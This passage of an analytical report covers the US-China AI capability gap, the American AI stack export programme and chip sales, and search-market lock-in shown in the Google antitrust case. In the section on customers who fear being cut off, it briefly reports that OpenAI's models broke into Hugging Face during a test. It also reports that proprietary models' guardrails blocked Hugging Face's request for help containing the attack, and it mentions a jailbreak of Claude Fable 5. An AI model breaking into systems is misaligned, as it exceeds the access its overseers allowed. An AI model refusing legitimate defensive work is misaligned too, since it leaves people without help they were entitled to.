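| 1 | 3.6 times | 2.388 | 2.265 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 45 times | 2.150 | 1.949 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 times | 1.995 | 1.810 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 336,000 times | 1.802 | 1.714 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 195 million times | 1.735 | 1.702 | 0.03 |

The difference grows at first because the frontier developer improves faster. Later it has almost no loss left to remove, while the meek developer keeps improving. The difference is largest after

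ln[ln(1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57) ÷ ln(1.4 × 2.8)] ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057 instead of 0.155, the peak comes after nearly a decade.

Chinese laboratories' budgets are growing too, so they are not meek in this sense. If a follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute, the part of its loss above 1.7 stays about 43% larger than the leader's. The difference in loss shrinks as both improve, but the follower still reaches each level of loss later than the leader.

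Gundlach and colleagues are less sure that their argument holds for models that learn from trial and error or from synthetic data, because such models can go beyond imitating human text. A small difference in loss can also come with a large difference in ability. For example, a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict some words, but those words are so rare in ordinary text that learning the rules lowers the loss only slightly.

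### Success rates and task lengths

In July 2026 a team including all three authors qualified the argument. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that the gap can shrink on one scale and grow on another, even for the same two models. If performance P depends on compute, they call a measure "meek" when

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows

for any starting compute C₀ and any yearly growth factors b > a > 1. Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers eventually get close to that limit. A measure without one is usually "mighty", meaning that the gap never disappears. The exceptions grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

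If a model has to get every step of a task right and its chance of an error at each step is ε, the longest task it can finish with probability q has about −ln(q)/ε steps. The table compares two models on a ten-step task and on the longest task each can finish half the time.

| Error per step, leader and follower | Success on a ten-step task | Longest task at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 99.0% and 98.0% | 693 and 346 steps |
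| 0.01% and 0.05% | 99.9% and 99.5% | 6,931 and 1,386 steps |
| 0.001% and 0.01% | 99.99% and 99.9% | 69,314 and 6,931 steps |

Customers with ten-step tasks would soon stop noticing a difference between the models, but those who want an agent to work alone for as long as possible would see the leader's advantage grow from twofold to tenfold. Export controls would only delay a rival on short tasks, but could sustain a gap on long autonomous work.

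Coding agents make long tasks valuable, so part of the most profitable market probably belongs to the second kind. Even there, the gap had not visibly widened by September 2026. Mozilla estimated that closed models could handle tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours, and that this length doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models can. Mozilla also found that the task length for open-weight models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. But Mozilla promotes open models, and its data end before the latest American releases.

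The theory also assumes that every developer benefits from general progress in hardware and algorithms. If leaders keep more of their methods secret, followers will take longer to catch up, even on simple tasks. Where one supplier gets the whole contract, a tiny advantage may be enough to win it.

### What a steady lag shows

If the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's stays the same, the lag between them should stay constant too. Leading laboratories have raised training compute about fourfold a year, and better algorithms multiply its effect by about 2.8, so effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap in compute equals about 11 months of progress. If distillation and copying make the follower's compute four times as effective, the remaining 2.5-fold gap equals four and a half months. That is close to several of the measured lags, but fourfold is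 only one value within Epoch AI's loose estimate.

Epoch AI thinks the overall compute gap between American and Chinese laboratories has not changed much, which would explain why the capability gap has not either. Its evidence is thin, and the gap in training compute alone has grown somewhat. Still, if the leaders' revenue had already been buying them a growing share of compute, the overall compute gap should have widened. The steady capability lag is therefore some evidence against compounding up to early 2026, but it is little guide to what would happen if the compute gap did widen. By the calculation above, a thirtyfold gap instead of a tenfold one would add about five and a half months to the lag.

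Imitation could also keep the lag steady. If Chinese developers mainly follow the American leaders, as Second Thoughts suggests, the lag reflects the time it takes to copy a model, and a larger compute gap might not lengthen it much. Progress in China would then slow whenever the American leaders did.

These explanations will be hard to separate in 2027, because chip controls and safeguards against distillation tightened at about the same time. Comparing developers may help. If Moonshot falls behind while Zhipu and DeepSeek keep up on Huawei's chips, lost access to foreign compute is the more likely cause. If all three fall behind, distillation probably mattered more.

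The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI put the average gap at three months and 7 index points in October 2025, and at four months and 8 points in May 2026. If AI research speeds up, each month of lag will correspond to a larger difference in capability.

### What a few months cost

According to Second Thoughts, a lag of about eight months is enough to make a product uncompetitive. Anthropic's reliance on its newest models suggests why. A developer that far behind competes mainly for the kind of work that earns Anthropic less than a fifth of its revenue.

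Open-weight models also earn less per unit of use. In 2025 they accounted for about a fifth of use but only 4% of revenue, according to taz's *Report zu offenen KI-Modellen*. On those figures, closed models earned about six times as much per unit of use.

Chinese models have since gained users quickly. On OpenRouter, use of the top American labs' models rose by two thirds between May and June 2026, while use of the top Chinese ones tripled, according to Mint's *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. By August, seven of the ten most used models there were Chinese and open-weight. But most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing.

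Cheap open-weight models mainly lower the price of older abilities. The price of output comparable to GPT-4's fell from about $20 per million tokens in 2023 to $0.40 in 2026, according to Mozilla figures in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Mozilla credits open models with much of the drop, because Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek forced other sellers to respond in 2024. But if the leaders cut the cost of a given ability tenfold each year, as Second Thoughts estimates, their costs fell far more than fiftyfold over the same period. Competition may have done more to pass those savings on to customers than to create them.

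The newest abilities remain expensive. Kimi K3 costs about a third as much as Claude Fable 5, according to @IT, yet many customers still pay for the better model. A leader can charge extra until a cheap model catches up, so a four-month lag gives it roughly four months to earn back what it spent. In about that time, GPT-5 earned far less than it cost to develop. Even a follower that makes little money can therefore weaken the loop in which a leader's revenue pays for more compute.

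Developers may not be able to keep giving their best models away. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, has said open-weight models cost a lot to develop and often lack a clear business model. Alibaba uses its models to attract cloud customers, and a Chinese state fund of about $8 billion supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Even so, Moonshot has tightened its licence terms, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model.

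Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also gain a technical edge by training directly on user feedback, which a developer doesn't receive when customers run its model on their own machines. But a Chinese developer that closed its model would lose an advantage of open weights, which let companies elsewhere run the model on chips that the developer itself can't buy.

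## The United States programme to export a full AI stack

Chinese developers have few chips to sell abroad, but anyone can download their open-weight models. The American government has responded by making distribution a national strategy. It wants foreign governments and companies to run their AI on American chips, clouds and models. This applies the compounding argument to a country instead of a company. The government expects that customers who start with American technology will stay with it, and that their spending will pay for the next generation.

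### What a package contains and who can offer one

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. In it, he directed the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" packages with five layers: hardware (including cloud services and networking), data systems, models, security, and applications for fields such as healthcare or farming.

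Companies apply as consortia, under rules set out in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). An American company must lead each consortium. No member may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, or have a majority owner there. The Commerce Department presumes that a package has enough American content if 51% of the value of its hardware comes from manufacturing in the United States, though it can make exceptions. The company that owns the model must normally be at least 51% American-owned. In exceptional cases a foreign company may supply the model or most of the hardware, but only in a package for its home country.

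The Commerce Department puts the packages it approves on a list that American diplomats show to foreign buyers. It also offers faster review of export licences and refers companies to federal agencies that can provide loans, guarantees, equity or political risk insurance. Approval doesn't guarantee a licence, financing or a customer.

The Commerce Department received 78 applications by the June 2026 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November it approved the first 33 consortia, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). The department now calls the scheme the American SI Exports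 Program, where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". On 30 November it was due to start taking applications for single deals that don't have to include every layer, which suggests that some buyers want only part of the stack.

Nearly 16 months after the order, these companies were on the menu, but several steps remained before a data centre would be working abroad. The largest recent commitment came from a separate agreement between governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). American companies will operate 200,000 of them in data centres there, and QAI, the national AI company, can receive the other 100,000.

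### How market share became the goal

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave a numerical measure of success for the strategy before Trump signed the order. In June 2025 he said the United States would have won if American technology made up 80% of the world's compute in five years, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. In July he applied the same threshold to American companies' market share and said that 80% for Huawei would mean "we did something very, very wrong", according to the Washington Examiner article *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*.

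In September 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said "the metric is market share" and suggested measuring it by the tokens that models process, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). In March 2026 William Kimmitt, the Commerce under secretary for international trade, said continued American leadership depended on exporting AI to allies, according to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026).

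These measures can give opposite results. American technology may already have accounted for close to 80% of the world's AI compute when Sacks spoke, counting Nvidia's share of over 60% and the chips that Google and Amazon design. Counting tokens favours cheap models, such as the Chinese ones that have become popular on OpenRouter. Chinese models also led in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, with 41% of the total in 2025 compared with 31% for American ones (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, 2026). The United States would be well ahead on revenue.

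Market share also measures a position at one moment. A country could hold 80% of the market for years because its rivals have nothing to sell, then lose that share soon after they have a competing product.

### Selling chips to China

Sacks also wanted the United States to have far more compute than China. That goal conflicts with market share when the customer is Chinese.

In July 2025 the administration reversed a ban on selling China Nvidia's H20, a chip less powerful than the company's best. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States would sell China only its "fourth best" chips, but enough of them that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and argued for taking market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*).

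In a letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected that the H20 was much better than anything Huawei could make. A chip that is obsolete in the United States can still be the best one available in China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that even older chips would help China improve its models, which then compete with American ones in the same market. Krishnan replied that each sale deprives Huawei of revenue and so slows its development.

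American chip sales in China take orders from Huawei only when Huawei could have filled those orders itself. Suppose Chinese customers want 5 million chips and Huawei can make 2 million. If American companies sell them another million, China has 3 million chips instead of 2 million and Huawei loses no sales. If Huawei could make all 5 million, it would lose a million orders to the same American sale, and China's total would stay at 5 million.

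China has been closer to the shortage in this example. Goujon and colleagues estimate that Chinese factories could make the processors for 1.2 million to 6 million Huawei AI chips in 2027, though a lack of advanced memory may mean that fewer are finished. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its much faster Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Amodei's objection is therefore stronger in the short run, but Krishnan's reply will become stronger if Huawei's output catches up with demand.

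The plan also needed China's cooperation. Tom's Hardware reported that China told its technology companies to stop ordering the H20 after Lutnick's remark, which Chinese leaders found insulting. China's effort to replace foreign chips, already several years old, then intensified.

Refusing to sell also encourages China to build substitutes. American controls restrict exports of advanced chipmaking machines to China. Since the second quarter of 2024, sales in China by the five leading foreign makers of such machines have shrunk by 3% a year, while those by the top five Chinese makers have grown by 36% a year. Since China builds alternatives under either policy, the stronger case for restriction is that it limits Chinese compute in the meantime. American AI companies spent ten times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2025, up from five times in 2022 and 2023.

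The administration requires chipmakers to give the government a share of their revenue from sales to China. This weakens its own argument about revenue because, as Axios points out, companies can't invest that money in their next chips.

### Chips for friendly countries

Exports to allies raise a milder version of the same problem. While chips are scarce, American developers can't use the exported ones at home. A new foreign customer then does little to increase a chipmaker's output, though it may raise chip prices.

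The amounts are modest so far. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If each chip authorised for Qatar did the work of four H100s, the 300,000 chips would equal 6% of that total, and QAI's third would equal 2%. Delivery would take two years, during which the world total will probably grow several times over.

American operators can also use chips abroad to serve American developers. Sacks named electricity as the area where China had an advantage, because China had doubled its grid in a decade while American capacity stayed roughly flat. If a chip would otherwise wait for a power connection in Virginia, installing it in Qatar may not leave American developers with less computing power.

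The export rules increasingly favour this arrangement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which limits Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the risk of diversion is higher. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they report certain information. Chip exports to the United Arab Emirates now need licences too, with an exception for preapproved organisations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). American cloud companies can therefore expand in several of these markets more easily than local companies can buy the chips.

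### How hard each layer is to leave

Hardware is the hardest layer to replace. Small developers may not have the money to adapt programs written for Nvidia's CUDA software to other chips, though larger ones such as Anthropic have made their software run on several kinds. If a customer switches from Nvidia to Google, Nvidia loses a sale but the American share doesn't change, so customers can be locked in to a country's hardware even when they can easily leave any one of its companies.

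The same applies to cloud services. OpenAI went from one provider to many in three years, but most of its choices were American. Outside China, Chinese cloud companies have barely competed for AI customers. Goujon and colleagues expect this to continue until 2030 and see the programme as an attempt to win customers during that time. The high American share of the market is weak evidence of lock-in, because few customers have had a Chinese alternative to switch to. American pressure has also limited Chinese competition. Huawei reportedly tried to sell small numbers of AI chips in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but those efforts faded under the threat of an American reaction.

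Models are much easier to replace, and many companies already use several at once. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase nearly halved its spending on AI while its developers' use grew rapidly, partly by sending routine work to Chinese models from Zhipu and Moonshot by default. The export programme excludes Chinese models from its packages, but a customer with its own American chips can download one later.

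Applications may retain customers better, because employees get used to them and companies keep their records in them. But those customers are loyal to the application's seller. Salesforce's package, for example, runs on its own models and on other companies', so Salesforce could change the model without its customers having to learn a new product.

Chipmakers benefit from the strongest lock-in, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell the layer that customers can replace most easily. This weakens the case that foreign spending will pay for the next generation of AI. A country could fill its data centres with Nvidia chips and run Chinese models on them without paying an American model developer anything. Nvidia does invest some of its profits in OpenAI, but this funds model development much less directly than sales of OpenAI's models would.

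### Huawei's telecom networks

China has already tried a similar strategy in telecoms. Before the introduction of 4G, it reportedly told its phone operators to reserve at least 70% of their equipment purchases for the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE, and more than 90% for 5G. This gave the two companies a large protected market, and they then expanded abroad with generous export financing and diplomatic support. China had almost no share of the world market for mobile-network radio equipment at the start of the century, but its sales now match those of the United States and its partners. Huawei and ZTE have made about half of 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7 since 2018, according to Goujon and colleagues.

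Governments that later judged the equipment a security risk found it expensive to remove. The American telecoms regulator put the cost of replacing it in small carriers' networks at about $5 billion. Congress initially provided $1.9 billion and didn't authorise the rest until December 2024. Britain decided in 2020 that operators must remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government expected its restrictions on Huawei to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

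Cheap finance can win a lasting share of a market, and the American programme offers some of the same tools. But these removals show that a government can break lock-in if it is worried enough and can afford to replace the equipment. Huawei lost these customers because their governments stopped trusting China, even though its equipment still worked and was often cheaper.

Switching suppliers is probably easier for AI hardware than for a phone network. A phone operator has to replace radio equipment at thousands of sites while keeping its service running, whereas AI chips sit in a few buildings. The chips also become outdated within several years, which gives the customer a regular chance to choose another supplier.

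### Customers who fear being cut off

American policy has already given customers a reason to worry. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which affected every user. Someone had found a way round the safety limits of one of them, Fable 5, only days after it went on sale. Anthropic restored the models after nearly three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Goujon and colleagues report that the episode strengthened calls for "sovereign AI", systems that a country controls itself.

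Safety limits can have a similar effect. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face asked proprietary models for help, but their guardrails blocked the request. It instead contained the attack with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines.

The best counterargument to the claim that dependence drives customers away is that few countries can replace the whole American stack. Most will probably reduce their dependence where it is easiest, by keeping American chips and adding open-weight models. The programme can partly accommodate this by letting a country's own company supply the model. It can also include American open-weight models, which a foreign government could keep running even if the United States withdrew its support, as long as that government controlled the computers.

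China may be giving customers a similar reason for caution. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

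No government can take back a model that customers have already downloaded. But China could delay or withhold the next one.

### The foreign layers of the American stack

American companies design most of the world's AI chips but depend on other countries to make them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the layers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares:

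HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The index is 10,000 when a single supplier has the whole market. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration. American regulators consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

| Layer | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 | About a dozen developers |
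| Cloud services | 1,410 | 7.1 | Mostly American companies |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1.0 | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Gallium production | about 9,800 | 1.0 | China |

The gallium figure counts countries and most of the others count companies, so the index doesn't compare national power directly. Counted by country, cloud services would be far more concentrated than they appear in the table. The table still shows how many steps before the finished chip depend on one or two foreign suppliers. TSMC also manufactures most of the processors, and Japan's Tokyo Electron makes some of the machines used in chip factories.

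Some of what a foreign customer pays for an "American" package therefore goes to Taiwan and South Korea. American chipmakers also can't increase exports faster than these suppliers expand, even if diplomats find more customers. For these reasons, Commerce's willingness to waive the 51% rule for hardware may matter a good deal.

The United States also needs its partners' help to restrict China. In August 2026 Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing controlled machines in Chinese chip factories. China could retaliate by restricting exports of tungsten, magnets or other materials that toolmakers need.

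Akimitsu argues that the main danger is losing an input such as gallium altogether, since each one makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a large price rise would barely matter. China has a hold on gallium, but other countries could produce it if they built the plants, because it is a trace by-product of common aluminium ores and doesn't depend on rare deposits.

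## Web search: a lead protected by default placement

American officials pursue market share abroad because they expect customers to stay with the technology they start with. Web search offers unusually good evidence on whether and why customers stay. In October 2020 the US Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google for illegally maintaining a monopoly in search, and most other states soon filed a similar case. Executives from Google, Apple and Microsoft testified under oath in 2023, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google.

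### The loop in court

In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) for the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Judge Mehta describes a feedback loop. Data on what people search for and click on helps a search engine improve its results. Better results attract more users, who attract advertisers and their revenue. Google spends part of that revenue on default placement, so that a phone or browser sends searches to Google unless the user changes the setting. The defaults bring in more searches and more data.

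Google handled 80% of American searches in 2009 and 89% in 2020. Its lead compounded slowly, from four times as many searches as all its rivals combined to more than eight times as many. Much of the gain seems to have come from the move to phones. Google's share was 84% on desktop computers, not far above its 2009 level, but 95% on mobile devices, where it held the main defaults.

In 2021 Google paid Apple, Mozilla (which makes the Firefox browser), Android phone makers and mobile carriers $26.3 billion for default placement. This was almost four times its other search costs combined, and about 18% of the $146 billion it earned from advertising. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. The contracts covered half of all American searches. Another 20% came through user-downloaded copies of Google's Chrome browser.

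The payments also discouraged Apple from becoming a competitor. Apple estimated that running its own search engine would cost $6 billion a year. In 2018 it calculated that if it left Google, it would lose more than $12 billion in revenue over five years, even if it kept 80% of the searches.

Mehta accepted that Google had the best search engine and had earned much of its success. He ruled that the contracts were illegal because they closed half the market to rivals and denied them the data they needed to improve.

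### How much more data improves results

Google uses data from its users at every stage of search, from choosing which pages to copy to ranking them. One of its ranking systems, Navboost, records which pages people clicked on after each search. Google trains it on 13 months of data, and Microsoft's Bing would need over 17 years to collect as much. The gap is widest for unusual searches. An expert for the government examined 3.7 million distinct search phrases and found that 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

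Witnesses agreed that each extra piece of data helps less than the one before. Mehta thought it "far from established" where the returns start to diminish, and pointed out that Google still pays to store large amounts of data. But that spending shows only that the data is worth more than it costs to store and process, and a rival could have a good search engine without it.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, a study they first circulated in 2025, estimated the returns from Bing's own records. They followed 43,991 new search phrases for a year and measured how often people clicked on the top result as Bing gained experience with each phrase. The kind of person searching for a phrase can change over time, so they counted only changes in clicks that they could attribute to a change in the top result. Their formula is

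click rate = α + β × (n^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

where n is the number of earlier searches for the phrase, α is 0.181, β is 0.0056 and θ is 0.946. If θ were exactly 1, each tenfold increase in data would raise the click rate by the same amount. With the estimated values, going from 1 search to 10 adds 1.4 percentage points, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 2.0. Nine extra searches at the start are therefore worth almost as much as 9,000 later on. If Bing had all of Google's data, its click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

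Two earlier studies that Allcott and colleagues cite found effects of similar size. A 2017 study by He and colleagues found that going from 300 to 1,900 searches raised the click rate by about 2 points, compared with 1.5 under the Bing formula. A 2023 study by Schaefer and Sapi found a gain of 3 to 5 points between 1 and 5,000 searches, compared with 6.1 under the formula.

All these estimates concern the relevance of results and leave out other uses of data, such as ad targeting. Mehta considered ad targeting important because a company that earns more from each search can pay more for defaults. The Bing estimate also relies on strong assumptions and uses only new phrases. Still, Bing's desktop results are nearly as good as Google's even though Bing has far less data, which fits the finding that a modest amount of data provides most of the benefit.

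### Whether better results attract users

In 2020 Google deliberately made its search results worse for about three months as a test. Quality fell by about twice as much as it would if Google removed Wikipedia from its index. Search revenue fell by less than 1%, so users hardly responded to a drop of that size. A Google witness warned that a larger drop might drive away disproportionately more users, and three months may be too short for Google's reputation to suffer.

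Bing's users may not respond much to worse results either. Allcott and colleagues secretly reversed the order of results for some people who had agreed to try Bing. These people rated Bing lower than others did, but its share of their searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The true effect could be anything from zero to about 9 points.

Larger differences in quality matter more. Yahoo had hundreds of millions of users in 1998, when Google began, but by 2009 it had given up producing its own search results. Quality also matters to the companies that sell default placement, as Microsoft found when it negotiated with Apple.

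Google's lead can reinforce itself even if extra data barely improves the results. Default placement brings searches, searches bring advertising revenue, and the revenue pays for the next round of default deals. I think this loop explains more of how long Google has led than the loop that depends on data.

### What a default is worth

Google estimated in 2020 that it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on iPhones and iPads, and $28 billion to $33 billion in net revenue, if Apple chose another default search engine.

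Firefox's default search engine was Yahoo from 2014 to 2017, under a deal that guaranteed Mozilla at least $375 million a year. The change cut Google's share of Firefox searches by about 20 points, to between 60% and 70%, and raised Yahoo's from around 10% to 30%. Most users still made the effort to keep using Google. Yahoo then showed more advertisements to earn back the guarantee, which made its service worse. Mozilla made Google the default again, and Google regained its old share.

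Critics of the ruling make a similar point about Windows. Microsoft's Edge browser comes with Windows and uses Bing by default, yet Google handles 80% of searches on Windows, mostly through Chrome. Geoffrey Manne, quoted in Reason's *Federal Court Rules That Google Illegally Maintained a Monopoly*, argues that this shows people use Google because they think it is the best. Mehta replied that defaults are weaker when the alternative is a well-known, high-quality product. Among people who stay with Edge, about 80% of searches go to Bing. Some of them probably prefer Microsoft's products, so that figure overstates the effect of the default.

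Defaults are also harder to change on phones. In 2016 Google expected that if it lost the default on Apple's devices, it would win back 70% of the lost searches on computers but only 30% on mobile devices.

### Paying people to use Bing

In spring 2024, Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment to separate habit from preference among American desktop users from an online survey panel. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and 1,461 kept it for the full two months. At the start, 96% of them used Google, and the researchers randomly assigned these users to groups.

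| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed them how to change bookmarks | 1% |
| Active choice | Asked them to choose a search engine and helped them set it | 2.5% |
| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again | 22% |
| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, with no reminder to switch back | 40% |

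During the two paid weeks, Bing's share was 31% among people offered $1, 64% among those offered $10 and 74% among those offered $25. Many people switched for a small payment, but about a quarter of those offered $25 turned it down, so some users strongly prefer Google.

A third of those who switched to Bing for $10 chose to keep it when the payment ended. In a follow-up survey of people who had stayed with Bing after a switch bonus, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% that they had got used to it. In the default-change group, 42% of those still using Bing had forgotten to switch back or thought it too much effort, while 38% preferred Bing. In the statistical model, the estimated cost of changing the setting is almost zero, but an estimated third or so of users never reconsider their choice.

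Google's default therefore works mainly because its users never try Bing, and so never learn that they might like it. Asking them to choose doesn't help if they already think Bing is bad. The researchers used the model to predict what various policies would do in the American desktop market.

| Change | Google's share | Yearly gain or loss per user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | $0 |
| Everyone pays attention and knows both products | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
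| Chrome asks new users to choose | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing becomes the default everywhere | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |

Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025) also found that the European Union's choice screen had a small effect. Even if habit and ignorance played no part in users' choices, Google would keep three quarters of the market, though Bing's share would more than double.

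The experiment covered only desktop computers, where defaults have the least effect, and its participants were younger and better educated than the average American adult. Microsoft supplied the Bing data. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

### Microsoft's $100 billion

Microsoft had more money than almost any other company, and it had its own operating system and browser. It invested nearly $100 billion in search over two decades, but Bing handled only about 6% of American searches in 2020 and had never held more than 12%. Microsoft earned $11.6 billion from search and news advertising in 2022, a large business but a small return on that investment.

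Microsoft had not anticipated the move to phones, so it needed another company's devices to reach mobile users. Around 2015 it offered Apple 90% of Bing's revenue from Apple's users, or a little under $20 billion over five years. It later offered 100%, and proposed selling Bing to Apple. Apple expected about $40 billion from Google over the same five years. Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services, testified that there was "no price that Microsoft could ever offer", because he considered Bing inferior and the switch risky.

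Google calculated that Microsoft would have to give Apple 122% of Bing's revenue to match the 33.75% share that Google was paying. This implies that Google expected to earn about 3.6 times as much as Bing from the same placement (122 ÷ 33.75). Google could therefore keep about two thirds of its revenue from the placement and still outbid Microsoft, even if Microsoft gave Apple all of Bing's. Microsoft believes its offers mainly helped Apple get a higher price from Google.

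Microsoft could have used its capital to gain some search share. By the experimental model's estimate, paying every Bing user $10 every two weeks would cut Google's desktop share to 52%. But that would cost $260 per user each year, and the users might leave when the payments stopped. Microsoft's own distribution also helped somewhat. Being the default in Edge brought Bing searches that helped it improve on desktop computers, and it gave Bing a secure minority of users, but it didn't give Bing a way to overtake Google.

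Neeva, a start-up founded by a former Google search executive, raised enough money to build its own index and used AI to make up for its lack of user data. By 2022 it answered about 60% of searches without using Bing. But it couldn't become a default on the major browsers or attract enough regular users, and it closed in May 2023.

Microsoft also gave Bing an early advantage in AI by adding the technology behind ChatGPT in 2023, and Google rushed to release Bard. Google still held about 90% of the world search market in 2024.

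### The remedies and the appeals

Mehta announced remedies in September 2025 and issued the final judgment that December. Google may no longer sign exclusive deals for its search engine or its AI products, according to Verdict's *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case*. It can still pay for default placement of both, but each contract can last only a year. Google doesn't have to sell Chrome or Android, although the government had wanted it to.

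Google must also share parts of its web index and user data with qualified competitors, and license its search results and text advertisements to them. *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a competitor can use Google's results for at most 40% of its searches in the first year. The limit then falls so that competitors have to build their own systems.

In his first ruling, in 2024, Mehta found that AI had not replaced the traditional ingredients of search and was unlikely to do so soon. By September 2025 he considered AI companies better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. He treated this as a reason for caution about harsher measures. Sharma is less hopeful, because Google can combine AI with its index, its user data and its defaults. Soon after the final judgment, Apple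 agreed to use Gemini in its voice assistant, Siri.

The experiment suggests that the remedies rely too much on sharing data and too little on exposing people to alternatives. But its estimate of the effect of data sharing applies to Bing, which already has a full index and plenty of searches. A small competitor would learn more from the same data, and an AI developer without its own index might benefit more from access to Google's index than from any record of clicks.

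The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but by May Google had still not had to share any data, because the committee overseeing the process had not settled licence terms, privacy safeguards or who qualified to receive it, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole ruling. It also objects to sharing data with companies such as OpenAI, which it says are succeeding without its help.

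The government and most of the states also appealed, and in July they asked the court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google replied in October that competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

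### What carries over to AI assistants

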